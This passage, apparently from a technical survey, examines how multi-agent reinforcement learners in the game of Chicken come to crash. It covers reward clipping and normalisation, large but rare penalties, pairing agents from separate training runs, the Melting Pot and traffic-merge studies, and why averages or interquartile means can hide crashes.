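Something similar may happen with language models. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that PPO training of these models usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model. This penalty works like a temperature, except that it pulls the agent towards the pretrained model's behavior instead of towards choosing each action half the time. If the payoffs were small compared with the drift penalty, the crash frequency would stay close to the pretrained model's.

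### Clipping and normalising rewards

Reward clipping replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below -1 with -1. DeepMind's researchers used it in the deep Q-network that learned to play dozens of Atari games in 2015. Scores in those games differ enormously in size, and clipping let the researchers use the same learning rate for all of them. However, it also prevents the agent from distinguishing a large reward from a small one.

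When the crash payoff is -100, clipping changes it to -1, the same as the payoff for swerving alone. Going straight then *weakly dominates* swerving, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. Going straight earns 1 instead of 0 against a co-player that swerves, and both actions earn -1 against one that goes straight.

If the co-player always went straight, an agent would have no reason to prefer either action. But at an exploration rate of 0.1, a co-player that prefers to go straight still swerves in 5% of rounds, and only an agent that goes straight gains from those rounds. Both agents therefore learn to go straight, so they crash in about 90% (0.95²) of rounds. The training program records an average reward of -0.90 per round, but the agents lose 90 points per round in the actual game.

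When both agents mostly go straight, going straight earns only slightly more than swerving, at -0.90 versus -0.95 on average in clipped rewards. With a learning rate of 0.1, random variation in the agents' reward estimates is about twice as large as that difference, so they would sometimes prefer swerving for a while. The 90% figure therefore assumes a low learning rate.

Clipping has the opposite effect with the 3-2-1-0 payoffs. The payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 all become 1, while the crash payoff stays 0. Swerving now weakly dominates going straight, so both agents learn to swerve, and at an exploration rate of 0.1 the crash frequency falls from 4.75% to 0.25%. Adding the same number to every payoff does not change a game's equilibria, but it can determine whether agents with clipped rewards crash almost always or almost never.

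Later training programs often *normalise* rewards instead, dividing them by a running estimate of their standard deviation. This keeps a crash 100 times as bad as swerving alone, but the divisor depends on how often the agents crash. If both agents independently go straight half the time, the standard deviation with the -100 payoffs is about 43, so a temperature of 1 has the same effect as a temperature of 43 on the original rewards. At the mixed equilibrium, the standard deviation is about 1, so normalising makes almost no difference.

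At a temperature of 1, normalising can make agents nearly insensitive to the size of the penalty. If the estimate used for normalising keeps up with how the agents currently play, a larger penalty raises the loss from a crash and the divisor by almost the same factor. The shared softmax network crashes in 7.2% of rounds when the penalty is 100 points and in 6.9% when it is 1,000.

The effect nearly disappears when the entropy coefficient is low. At 0.01, a common setting for PPO, the network crashes in 0.011% of rounds with the -100 payoffs, close to the 0.01% at the mixed equilibrium. So a published crash frequency is hard to interpret without knowing both the entropy coefficient and how the rewards were processed.

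### Why agents struggle to learn from a rare, large penalty

All the frequencies above assume that the agents know their average payoffs accurately. With a larger penalty, an agent needs more experience to learn the average payoff of going straight.

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes the problem for self-driving cars. If a drive earns between -1 and 1 without an accident and -r with one, accidents that happen with probability p lower the average reward by pr. When r is much smaller than 1/p, this loss is negligible, and the car may learn to accept accidents because reckless overtaking succeeds more often. To keep the probability of an accident to one in a billion, r would have to be far more than a billion.

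A penalty that large makes the rewards extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance of the reward is at least about pr², where p is the probability of an accident on a drive and r is the penalty. This bound is larger than r when r exceeds 1/p, and it grows with the square of the penalty if the accident rate stays the same. They argue that the gradient estimated from those rewards has the same problem, though their proof covers only the reward. The agent also has to sample about 1/p drives on average before it experiences an accident.

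In Chicken, the rule that r must exceed 1/p applies to an agent's risk of crashing when it goes straight. At the mixed equilibrium with a crash penalty of c, that risk is 1/c. Crashes are rarer across all rounds because both players have to go straight in the same round. A penalty of about 31,600, rather than a billion, would be enough for a pair to crash only once in a billion rounds.

The sampling problem remains, though. When two agents at the mixed equilibrium with the -100 payoffs estimate their gradients from batches of 4,096 rounds, about two-thirds of the batches contain no crash, and all of those push the agents towards going straight more often. A batch with one crash pushes them back about 1.4 times as hard. These pushes cancel out over many batches, but most individual updates make the agents more likely to go straight.

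If the co-player goes straight in 2% of rounds, twice q*, going straight is 1 point worse than swerving on average. An agent that goes straight 100 times has a 13% chance of never crashing, and would then estimate that going straight always wins. Even after 200 attempts, its estimate is typically off by about 1 point, which is as large as the difference it needs to detect. If it goes straight in only 1% of rounds, those 200 attempts take 20,000 rounds.

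With a crash cost of 1,000 and a co-player that again goes straight twice as often as q*, the same precision takes 2,000 attempts. The agent should now go straight in only 0.1% of rounds, so these attempts take 2 million rounds. A penalty ten times larger therefore requires a hundred times as many rounds. During that time the agents may crash more often than the theory predicts, or swerve more than they need to.

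Some remedies carry over to Chicken better than others. The standard way to reduce noise in policy gradient methods is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the average reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because rare accidents make the baseline just as hard to estimate.

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) divides training data into normal driving and rare critical events, such as crashes and near misses. If normal driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, the program can estimate the gradient from the critical events alone, which removes much of the noise. Chicken doesn't meet that condition. Agents learn to go straight only from rounds in which one agent goes straight and wins, so an agent trained only on crashes would learn to swerve. At the mixed equilibrium, the effect of those wins exactly balances that of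 the crashes.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) changes the agent's objective to give its worst outcomes more weight than its average outcome. The tests simulated unprotected turns and merges, and the agent controlled only its acceleration. The other cars followed fixed rules, so the tests don't show what happens when two such agents learn together.

Suppose each agent rates an action by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. With the -100 payoffs, the two actions are then equally good when the co-player goes straight in 0.1% of rounds instead of 1%. Two agents that randomise at that rate crash in 0.0001% of rounds, the same as if the crash penalty were ten times as large. They still have to learn this from crashes, and they have fewer crashes to learn from.

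Some driving benchmarks use small penalties instead. *AD4RL* (2024), a benchmark for agents that learn from recorded driving, scores an accident as -1 and combines it with four other terms in a weighted sum, where the accident term typically has the highest weight. An accident also ends the drive, so the agent loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. But the argument from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues implies that the penalty won't deter rare accidents unless the weight or the lost reward is very large.

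Their solution is to keep safety out of the learned part. A neural network chooses what they call "desires", such as a target speed and whether to give way to each nearby car. A separate planner, which doesn't learn, then finds a path that fits those choices and obeys hard constraints, such as never coming close to where another car is predicted to be at about the same time. The network can therefore learn to drive assertively without an enormous penalty for accidents.

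In Chicken, this would mean that an agent could choose to go straight but would still swerve if the other driver didn't. It may not prevent every crash, because it relies on predicting what the other driver will do. If two cars each predict that the other will yield, neither planner would intervene until its prediction changed, which may be too late to avoid a crash. Two LOLA agents crash because of the same mistaken prediction.

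Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried their system on a simulated double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and some have to cross to the other. They split the cars into two groups and trained one while keeping the other fixed, then swapped, for ten rounds. Training in turns should help prevent the lockstep that makes two similar learners crash together. But they used a proprietary simulator and planner, and they describe the experiment as a demonstration. They give no collision rate, so it isn't evidence of how well the constraints work.

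### Agents that weigh losses more heavily

In laboratory experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperate more often when the payoff for mutual defection is lower, although defecting is always the best reply. They therefore don't respond to payoffs like an agent that maximises its average reward. A larger crash penalty should have at least as strong an effect in Chicken, where it also changes the equilibrium.

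In *prospect theory*, the best-known model of how people deviate from maximizing average payoffs, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than equal gains, and overestimate small probabilities. Waldner and colleagues built agents on this model for their Chicken experiments, in which players lost 10 points in a crash. The agents weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and each additional point affects them less than the one before.

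With a reference point of zero, the stronger reaction to losses alone lowers q* in the mixed equilibrium from 10% to about 6.3%. Adding the overestimation of rare events lowers it to about 1.8%, so two such agents would crash in about 0.03% of rounds instead of 1%. For ordinary agents, the crash penalty would have to rise from 10 points to more than 50 to have the same effect.

The result also depends on the reference point against which the agent measures its rewards. In one version of the experiment, this is the co-player's recent average reward. If the co-player is winning and averaging +1, mutual swerving counts as a loss too, and q* rises to about 7%. This comparison makes the agent bolder, though still less bold than an agent that maximises its average reward.

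When the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, the loss-averse learner outscored the ordinary Q-learner in two of the three versions, including the one based on the co-player's rewards. This is surprising because a more cautious agent should usually yield. Loss aversion seems to have had little direct influence, since it changed the agent's choice in at most about 1% of rounds in these games. When the agents remembered two rounds, that share rose above 7% in some pairings, but Waldner and colleagues found no link between such changes and how often the agents mixed their actions.

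The published results show how often each agent swerved but not how often each pairing crashed, so they give no direct comparison of crash frequencies between loss-averse and ordinary learners. *Dynamic Simulation of the Game of Chicken*, an older simulation in which players learn from the previous round's result, found that the size of the crash penalty strongly affected how often a pair locked into cooperation, as did the probability of yielding and the temptation to go straight.

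Waldner and colleagues' training schedule shows how much the penalty could have mattered. Their ordinary Q-learners start with an exploration rate of 0.3, which falls by 0.5% after each of 500 episodes of 100 rounds. The target is 0.01, but the rate only falls to about 0.024 by the last episode. With a crash penalty of 10, fixed roles, in which one agent goes straight and the other yields, are stable once the rate is below 0.2, which happens after about 81 episodes. Agents in these roles still crash by accident in about 1.2% of rounds at the final exploration rate.

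With a crash penalty of 100, fixed roles would be stable only at exploration rates below 0.02, and the agents' rate never gets that low. If the agents' estimates were accurate, both would end up swerving, and they would crash in about 0.015% of rounds. Changing only the penalty would cut the crash frequency by a factor of about 80 and remove the fixed roles.

The non-learning agents are the only ones unaffected by the size of the penalty. They always expect their co-player to yield, so they never consider the crash payoff, and a pair of them would crash in every round even with a penalty of a million.

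## How often do trained agents crash with co-players they have never met?

Agents that never crash with their training partners should crash in about a quarter of their pairings with agents from other runs. This figure is calculated, because no study of two-player Chicken seems to have paired agents from different runs. The closest experiments used an eight-player version of Chicken, in which the researchers didn't count crashes, and a traffic simulation, in which one trained driver's collision rate tripled when the mix of other drivers changed.

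### Swapping partners between runs

Suppose every training run ends with one agent that always goes straight and one that always swerves. If two agents drawn at random from different runs meet, there is a 25% chance that both go straight, a 25% chance that both swerve, and a 50% chance that one goes straight while the other swerves. A quarter of pairings therefore crash in every round, and the rest never crash.

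With the -100 payoffs, the average return falls from 0 with the training partner to -25 with a stranger, the same as if both players chose by coin flip. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, it falls only from 2 to 1.5, although the agents crash just as often.

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained ten pairs of naive learners. The two players' averages were equal, which implies that each went straight in five runs. If player 1 from each run were paired with player 2 from every other run, both agents would go straight in 25 of the 90 combinations (27.8%). With a crash payoff of -5, the average return would drop from 2.00 to about 0.06.

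An even split is the worst case for this kind of swap. If player 1 had gone straight in all ten runs, no combination would crash. But chance decides which naive learner goes straight, so there's no reason to expect it to be the same player every time. A shaper went straight in all five of its runs, so a naive learner from another run would yield to it, but a shaper from another run would not.

Actually swapping these pairs might cause fewer crashes than predicted, because the agents see the outcome of the previous round. An agent that has learned to go straight has rarely seen a crash since early training, so it's hard to predict how it would respond to one. If one agent always gave way after the first crash, the pair would crash once in a 20-round game, and the crash frequency over all pairings would be a little over 1%.

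Agents that keep learning would also stop crashing eventually. With the -100 payoffs and a learning rate of 0.1, one crash would make two Q-learners switch to swerving. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, their estimate for going straight would take four crashes to fall from 3 to below 2, the payoff for mutual swerving. The 25% therefore applies to agents that have stopped learning after training, which is how most people would use them.

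Swapped agents crash in 25% of rounds because training coordinates two agents' choices and a swap removes that coordination, so the crash rate then depends only on how often each agent goes straight. Agents that take turns by round number also never crash with the partner they trained with. But if two agents from different pairs both learned to go straight in odd rounds, they crash in every odd round. Half of all swapped pairings would go straight in the same rounds and crash half the time, which again gives 25%.

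| What a pair learned | Crash frequency with training partner | Crash frequency with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| One always goes straight, the other always swerves | 0% | 25% |
| They take turns by round number | 0% | 25% |
| Both always swerve | 0% | 0% |
| Both randomise at q*, -100 payoffs | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Both randomise at q*, 3-2-1-0 payoffs | 25% | 25% |

Exploration noise during training affects how safe an agent is with strangers. With the -100 payoffs, agents that explore enough for both to learn to swerve would swerve with anyone. If they instead settle into roles, with one swerving and the other going straight, the one that goes straight could crash with a stranger. Neither kind of pair crashes when tested together without noise.

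### Training with many partners

Agents that train with many partners can't rely on one partner's habits. If agents in a population meet in random pairs and can't recognise their partners, an agent's best action depends only on whether the others, on average, go straight more or less often than q*. The share of straight choices therefore tends towards q*.

Sasidevan and Sinha describe the same result in terms of evolution. In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium is the only *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which means a small group of newcomers with a different strategy can't displace it. Newcomers who always go straight do as well as everyone else against the existing population, but they do worse against each other because they crash.

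A share of q* doesn't require every agent to randomise. It could also come from some agents that always go straight and others that always swerve. If k out of n agents always go straight, random pairs crash with frequency

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

No agent gains by switching as long as k lies between q*(n - 1) and q*(n - 1) + 1. With two agents, k is 1 and they never crash, so ordinary training in pairs is the smallest case of population training. The table assumes that every agent settles on one action:

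| Agents in the population | 3-2-1-0 payoffs, own population | 3-2-1-0 payoffs, another population | -100 payoffs, own population | -100 payoffs, another population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 8 | 21.4% | 25% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 24.7% | 25% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 25.0% | 25% | 0.009% | 0.01% |

With the -100 payoffs, only one agent needs to go straight in a population of up to about a hundred, so its members don't crash with each other. Agents from two separate populations of the same size crash less often when the populations are larger. Training eight agents together instead of two would cut crashes with strangers from 25% to 1.6%. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, adding agents doesn't help, because half of them go straight at any population size.

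Large populations may take a long time to divide like this. In the replicator model, the gap between two agents' log-odds of going straight grows at rate K(x - y)/(n - 1), where x and y are their probabilities of going straight. For the same x and y, the gap grows one-seventh as fast with eight agents as with two. Until they divide, all the agents go straight with probability about q*, and they crash in about q*² of rounds with members of any population.

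If agents can recognise each other, each pair can again settle who goes straight and who yields. Agent A could go straight against B and yield to C, but eight agents would need to settle 28 such pairings. A simpler solution is a rule based on something both agents can see, such as letting the car on the right go first. This prevents all crashes within the population, but a separately trained population may have learned that the car on the left goes first. When agents from the two populations meet, both go straight in half of the encounters and both yield in the other half. If each population is equally likely to learn either rule, strangers again crash 25% of the time.

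A trainer can also make agents safer by adding fixed partners to the population. Suppose a share h of the partners always go straight and the rest are learners. The learners then settle at a probability of going straight of

$$x=\frac{q^*-h}{1-h}$$

and at zero if h is above q*. With the -100 payoffs, having just over 1% of such partners is enough to teach every learner to swerve, even with strangers. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs and 30% of such partners, the learners go straight 28.6% of the time and crash with each other in 8.2% of rounds. Partners that always swerve have the opposite effect and make the learners bolder.

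There is little experimental evidence on this. *Melting Pot 2.0* trained five agents on a two-player version of Chicken, drawing two at random for each episode. If all five settled on fixed actions, two or three would go straight, and 10% or 30% of encounters would end in a crash. But trained agents usually meet the same partner more than 50 times per episode, so they could work out during the episode who goes straight and who swerves. The paper reports curves of average reward and does not count crashes.

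### The Melting Pot tests

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original version of that suite, which contains the most direct tests of Chicken with strangers. Eight agents train together for a billion steps, learning from the pixels they see. They then play without further learning alongside bots they have never met.

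The "hawk" and "dove" resources and the payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0 are the same as in *Melting Pot 2.0*. An encounter starts when one player zaps another. Players can see what others collect and choose whom to zap, so a careful agent can avoid hawks altogether.

The study compared three training methods. A3C is a standard policy gradient method, V-MPO is a newer general-purpose one, and OPRE was designed for several agents. Each also had a *prosocial* variant, in which the players share their rewards during training. For comparison, the researchers trained an "exploiter" directly on each test with bots, which gives a rough upper limit. The scores are average total rewards per tested agent over an episode, in the order A3C, OPRE, V-MPO:

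| Who plays | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight agents that trained together | 15.6, 14.8, 12.5 | 23.8, 24.7, 22.3 | none |
| Four agents and four bots, each mostly hawk or mostly dove | 15.6, 14.1, 12.0 | 12.0, 11.6, 12.3 | 15.2 |
| One agent and seven dove bots | 70.2, 72.4, 76.7 | 26.4, 21.2, 33.7 | 98.9 |
| Five agents and three hawk bots | 11.9, 10.9, 8.4 | 11.1, 11.2, 10.8 | 14.1 |
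| One agent and seven bots that look for doves to exploit | 14.1, 13.2, 13.9 | 7.7, 7.0, 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Two agents and six retaliating bots | 30.1, 26.2, 24.6 | 15.6, 15.6, 17.7 | 36.4 |
| Eight copies of one agent | 14.8, 14.6, 11.5 | 21.1, 21.7, 21.5 | none |

The test with three hawk bots comes closest to measuring crashes with strangers, because the agents have to avoid playing hawk when they meet a hawk. The A3C agents adapted fairly well, earning 84% of the exploiter's score. The V-MPO agents earned 60%, which could reflect either more crashes or fewer encounters.

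The prosocial agents did much better than the selfish ones when each group played among themselves, but they earned less than half as much against the dove bots. This was presumably because they kept playing dove when they could have won by playing hawk. In Chicken, the bots earned far more when they played with prosocial agents, although their returns were slightly less equal.

The retaliating bots play dove until a partner plays hawk against them, then try to play hawk against everyone for the rest of the episode. One aggressive agent can therefore cause many crashes, including with players who did nothing to provoke the bots. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best strategy is probably to play dove until near the end, but the selfish agents scored much higher than the prosocial ones. One likely reason is that, unlike in ordinary Chicken, the player with the lower reward leaves the game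 for 200 of the 1,000 steps, while the winner stays and can exploit the next dove.

That rule makes playing hawk more attractive than the payoffs suggest. Even a crash is asymmetric, because in a tie the player who fired stays and the other leaves. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, both players leave after every encounter, for 50 steps in the eight-player game and 5 in the two-player game. It also tests agents separately against bots that retaliate after one hawk encounter and bots that forgive the first. Researchers therefore can't treat results from the two versions as measurements of the same game.

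The test with eight copies of one agent suggests that the selfish agents had not split into fixed roles. If four of the eight trained agents had always played hawk and four had always played dove, they would have averaged 2.64 points per encounter during training. In the copies test, eight hawks would have earned nothing and eight doves would have earned 3 points each per encounter. The score would have been 1.5 on average across the eight agents, a fall of 43%. The selfish agents' scores fell by only 1% to 8%.

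Roles therefore don't seem to have attached to individual agents, as the theory predicts for a population with random partners. The number of encounters can vary between tests, but eight pure hawks would earn nothing, and extra encounters could hardly have made up for that. The study used one training run per method, so other runs might end differently. Leibo and colleagues also designed the suite to penalise fixed specialisation. At test time, the program draws each agent independently, so a hawk won't necessarily meet a dove.

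Neither version of the suite reports how often two hawks met. Readers can't work this out from the scores, because a total of 15 could come from five encounters between doves or from six at the mixed equilibrium. Meetings between hawks would be easy to count, since the software already logs an event for each encounter.

A crash frequency could be calculated without an arbitrary definition of a hawk by averaging the product of the two players' hawk shares over all encounters. If one player's resources are 90% hawk and the other's are 80%, they receive the same payoffs as if they crashed with a probability of 72%. In the newer version, this frequency could never reach 100%, because every player starts with one resource of each kind. A player who then collects eight hawk resources and no dove resources plays 90% hawk.

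### Merging with unfamiliar drivers

Leibo and colleagues motivate their suite with the example of a carmaker that can't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Tang's *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2019) studies a similar problem in simulation. Cars approach a "zipper merge" with up to ten other cars around. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also simulated this kind of merge, which they called a double merge. The learner controls its steering, acceleration and turn signals, and trains with PPO.

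The training partners changed in three stages:

- In stage 1, the learner drove only with rule-based cars, which follow the car in front and change lanes when there is a large enough gap.
- In stage 2, about 30% of the cars were rule-based, 30% used the finished stage 1 policy, and 40% used the policy in training.
- In stage 3, the mix was about 10% rule-based cars, 20% stage 1 policies, 30% stage 2 policies and 40% copies of the current policy.

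Tang then tested each policy in 250 random trials per mix, without exploration noise. Each cell gives the share of trips that ended in a successful merge, followed by the share that ended in a collision:

| Tested driver | Rule-based cars only | Half rule-based, half stage 1 | Stage 2 training mix | Stage 3 training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62.8%, 0.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
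| Stage 1 | 94.8%, 4.0% | 77.2%, 12.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Stage 2 | 96.0%, 3.6% | 91.2%, 4.4% | 95.2%, 3.2% | not tested |
| Stage 3 | 93.2%, 6.0% | 94.8%, 4.8% | 95.2%, 4.4% | 98.2%, 1.4% |

Only one result in the table comes from drivers that the policy hadn't trained with. The stage 1 policy had never met a copy of itself, and when copies made up half of the other cars, its collision rate rose from 4.0% to 12.4% (31 collisions instead of 10 in 250 trials), too large a difference to be chance. Tang warns that a policy trained with cars that always yield will learn to be extremely aggressive. When two such policies meet, each has learned that others give way, as two shapers would have in Chicken.

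Adding earlier policies to the training mix reduced this problem. The stage 2 policy had a collision rate of 4.4% in the same traffic, but it had trained with both kinds of car, so this result doesn't show how it handles unfamiliar drivers. The study's main result, 98.2% successful merges, also comes from the final policy's own training mix. All the learned drivers descend from the stage 1 policy, so testing the final policy with unfamiliar drivers would require independently trained policies or people.

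The headline improvement from 63% to 98% also compares different drivers in different traffic. Among rule-based cars only, the final policy merged successfully in 93.2% of trips, far more often than the rule-based driver it replaced, but its collision rate was 6.0%, up from 0.8%. The rewards help explain this. A successful merge earns 100 points and a collision loses 500, so, ignoring the smaller rewards, a car that would otherwise fail to merge gains on average by forcing its way in if the risk of a collision is below one in six.

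These collision rates aren't directly comparable with crash frequencies in Chicken because they count collisions per trip, and a trip can include several encounters. Merging cars also adjust to each other ten times a second, so a driver who starts to go can still brake, and drivers can use turn signals to show their intentions. Yielding usually causes a short delay, after which both cars can merge. Because one car is normally slightly ahead, even two copies of the same policy see different situations and can take different roles.

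Yielding is also less safe on a road than in Chicken, where swerving always prevents a crash. The most common collisions in Tang's simulation happened after the car in front stopped suddenly. In one example, the learned driver braked in time, but the car behind hit it.

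## Do average returns hide rare crashes?

Average returns reveal crashes when crashes happen often and are penalized far more heavily than any other outcome. They can hide crashes when the penalty is mild, when crashes are too rare to change the rounded average, or when only a few training runs crash. The median and the interquartile mean, the usual remedies for noisy averages, make this last problem worse because they leave out the runs that crash.

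### How many crashes an average can hide

LOLA's average of -85.96 against itself can only come from crashes, because no other outcome costs a player more than one point. With milder penalties, the same crash frequency barely changes the average. The table shows the average return per player, taken over both players:

| Payoffs | Average with no crashes | Average with 1% crashes | Crash frequency that rounding to two decimals can hide |
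|---|---|---|---|
| -100 payoffs | 0 | -1.00 | 0.005% |
| 3, 2, 1 and -5 | 2 | 1.93 | 0.07% |
| 3-2-1-0 payoffs | 2 | 1.98 | 0.25% |

With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, most readers would take an average return of 1.98 for noise around 2. The margin of error on one player's average can also be many times larger than this 0.02 drop, because it mostly reflects which player went straight in each run. Researchers could avoid this by publishing the two players' total return for each run, with its own margin of error.

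Lu and colleagues report a score of -0.0 for two naive learners. Even with a crash penalty of 100, that rounded score is consistent with crash frequencies up to 0.05%, five times the rate at the mixed equilibrium. It therefore doesn't show whether naive learners crash more or less often than theory predicts for players who randomise.

One player's score can also stay the same while the crash frequency changes. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways, with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks. Both versions scored -0.94 against LOLA. LOLA scored 0.87 against one and 0.91 against the other, which gives crash frequencies of 0.035% and 0.015%. The main results include only the better version of M-FOS for each opponent, and M-FOS's own scores don't reveal the difference in crash frequency here.

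### When only a few runs crash

Suppose a researcher trains ten pairs with the -100 payoffs. Two pairs crash in every round, and the other eight average 0. The mean is -20, which is alarming but doesn't show that eight pairs are fine. The median is 0, and so is the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. A reader who saw only the median or the interquartile mean would conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

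*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the interquartile mean to avoid problems with the mean and the median. Deep reinforcement learning studies usually train each method only 3 to 10 times per task, because more runs would take too much computing. They then combine the scores from many tasks, such as dozens of Atari games, into one number. A few games with enormous scores can dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but it would stay the same if the method scored zero on nearly half the games, and it varies a lot from one set of runs to the next.

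To measure that variation, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and repeatedly drew small samples from those runs. With the median, they needed about 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement reliably. They needed far fewer with the interquartile mean, because it averages the middle half of the scores, while the median depends mostly on their order.

These arguments depend on outliers being distractions. In Atari, an outlier is typically one game with an unusually high score. In Chicken, the outliers are the crashes, which a safety test is meant to find. Researchers now use the interquartile mean well beyond games. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports it because it is "less sensitive to seed outliers than the sample mean", but avoids the problem by also reporting the mean, which includes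 the outliers.

The interquartile mean can also exaggerate crashes. If LOLA got its score because 86% of pairs always crashed and 14% never did, the safe pairs would all fall in the top quarter of scores. The interquartile mean would exclude them and be -100, as if every pair always crashed.

Average returns are especially likely to hide crashes in tests with unfamiliar partners. If a quarter of the pairings between separate runs crash in every round, as expected with fixed roles, the interquartile mean of the pairs' average returns would be 0 with the -100 payoffs. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of the pairs, which are the ones that crash.

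Agarwal and colleagues recommend other tools that would reveal the two crashing runs. A *performance profile* plots the share of runs that score above each threshold. In the example, it would show 80% of runs above -50. The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, and runs above the target can't compensate for those below it. With a target of 0, the gap would be 20 points. Agarwal and colleagues also urge researchers to publish the results of every run, which would make the choice of summary much less important.

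With only ten runs, the share of runs that crash is uncertain. If two of ten crash, a 95% confidence interval for the true share extends from about 3% to 56%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend *bootstrap* intervals, which come from drawing new samples from the original runs, with repeats. About 11% of such samples would contain neither crashing run, so the 95% interval for the mean return would extend from -50 to 0, even though two runs crashed. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method is less useful for a single task with few runs.

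Some studies of other tasks have reported only the highest score from training or from several runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that this practice could change results by more than the real difference between algorithms. In Chicken, the best of ten runs could look perfect even if the other nine crashed constantly.

### What the Chicken studies published

The table shows what each study published and whether a reader can work out how often its agents crashed. Payoffs are in the order T, R, S, P.

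| Study | Learners | Payoffs | Runs | Published | Recoverable crash frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Naive learners, LOLA, M-FOS, M-MAML | 1, 0, -1, -100 | 10 | Both players' averages, no spread | Yes, after training |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Language models trained with PPO | 3, 2, 1, -5 | 10 for naive pairs, 5 with a shaper | Plots of outcome shares during training, both players' averages afterwards | Yes after training, roughly during it |
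| Willi and colleagues | LOLA, SOS, CGD, HOLA, COLA | 1, 0, -1, -100 | Not stated for Chicken | Plots, and a description of which methods crash or swerve | Roughly at best |
| Reddi and Vinnicombe | Two deep Q-networks in a grid world | Ranked, no numbers | Not stated | A description of the roles | No |
| *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* | Naive learners, LOLA, SOS | 40, 30, 0, -30 | 100 | Plots of the four joint outcomes, averages | Yes, from the plots |
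| Waldner and colleagues | Ordinary and loss-averse Q-learners | 1, 0, -1, -10 | 50,000 rounds per pair | How often each agent swerved, average rewards | Roughly |
| The two *Melting Pot* suites | Deep networks in groups of two or eight | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1 per method in the original | Average rewards | No |
| Tang | Simulated cars trained with PPO | 100 for a merge, -500 for a collision | 250 trials per traffic mix | Collision rates | Yes, counted directly |

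Only Tang published a crash rate, and that study simulates merging traffic instead of Chicken itself. The best records from studies of the matrix game are plots of how often each joint outcome occurred.

The plots from Garcia Segura and colleagues show more than average returns could, because they have separate curves for mutual swerving, each of the two split outcomes and crashes throughout training, with 95% confidence bands. Readers can see whether crashes come in an early burst and whether the agents avoid them by splitting into roles or by both swerving. Readers can't tell which way the agents avoid crashes from the averages in Lu and colleagues, because mutual swerving and evenly split roles both average 0.

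Plots show rare crashes poorly. On a graph five centimetres high, a crash frequency of 0.1% is a twentieth of a millimetre, which is thinner than the plotted line. For the trained agents, the published averages are more precise, because they imply a crash frequency below 0.1%. A table showing the share of each outcome would be better than either.

The averages leave out rounds with invalid tokens, but the plots also include a curve for these rounds. About 1% of actions are invalid tokens, so they could affect up to 2% of rounds, many times the highest crash frequency consistent with the averages.

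Whether these rounds matter depends on how a real system would handle an invalid answer. If a car that receives no valid command carries on as before, an invalid answer amounts to going straight. The pair would then crash whenever the yielding agent gave one, because its co-player always goes straight. At a rate of 1%, these crashes would outnumber those recorded in the test by more than ten to one.

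### How many crash-free trials are enough?

A test with no crashes doesn't show that the crash frequency is zero. If each trial independently ends in a crash with probability p, the chance of n trials without a crash is (1 - p)^n. The highest p that still gives this result at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about -3. A hundred trials without a crash rule out crash frequencies above about 3%. Ruling out 0.01%, the crash rate at the mixed equilibrium with the -100 payoffs, takes about 30,000 trials without a crash.

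*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that even that many episodes would be far too few to test. It controlled a simulated human body and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the same formula, a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would take about 330,000 episodes. The agent had trained for only 300,000, so a test as long as its training could still have missed the problem.

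The formula assumes independent trials, and the rounds of a repeated game may not be independent. In the test that Garcia Segura and colleagues ran, ten pairs played 20,000 rounds (100 games of 20 rounds per pair), but the number of independent trials depends on what the researcher wants to know. If none of those rounds had ended in a crash, the bounds would be:

| What counts as a trial | Number of trials | 95% upper bound |
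|---|---|---|
| A round | 20,000 | 0.015% of rounds |
| A game | 1,000 | 0.3% of games |
| A training run | 10 | 26% of runs |

The first bound applies if crashes are isolated slips that are equally likely in any round. The second applies if something that happens early in a game determines whether the pair crashes, so that 20 rounds provide little more information than one. The third concerns the next pair that someone trains, which could fail to settle into roles even though the first ten succeeded. (For so few trials, 3/n is too crude, so the 26% comes from the exact equation.)

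Partial dependence lies between the first two cases. If the correlation between any two rounds of a game is 0.1, 20 rounds contain about as much information as 7 independent ones. For a single pair, 2,000 crash-free rounds would then rule out crash frequencies above about 0.4%, compared with 0.15% if the rounds were independent.

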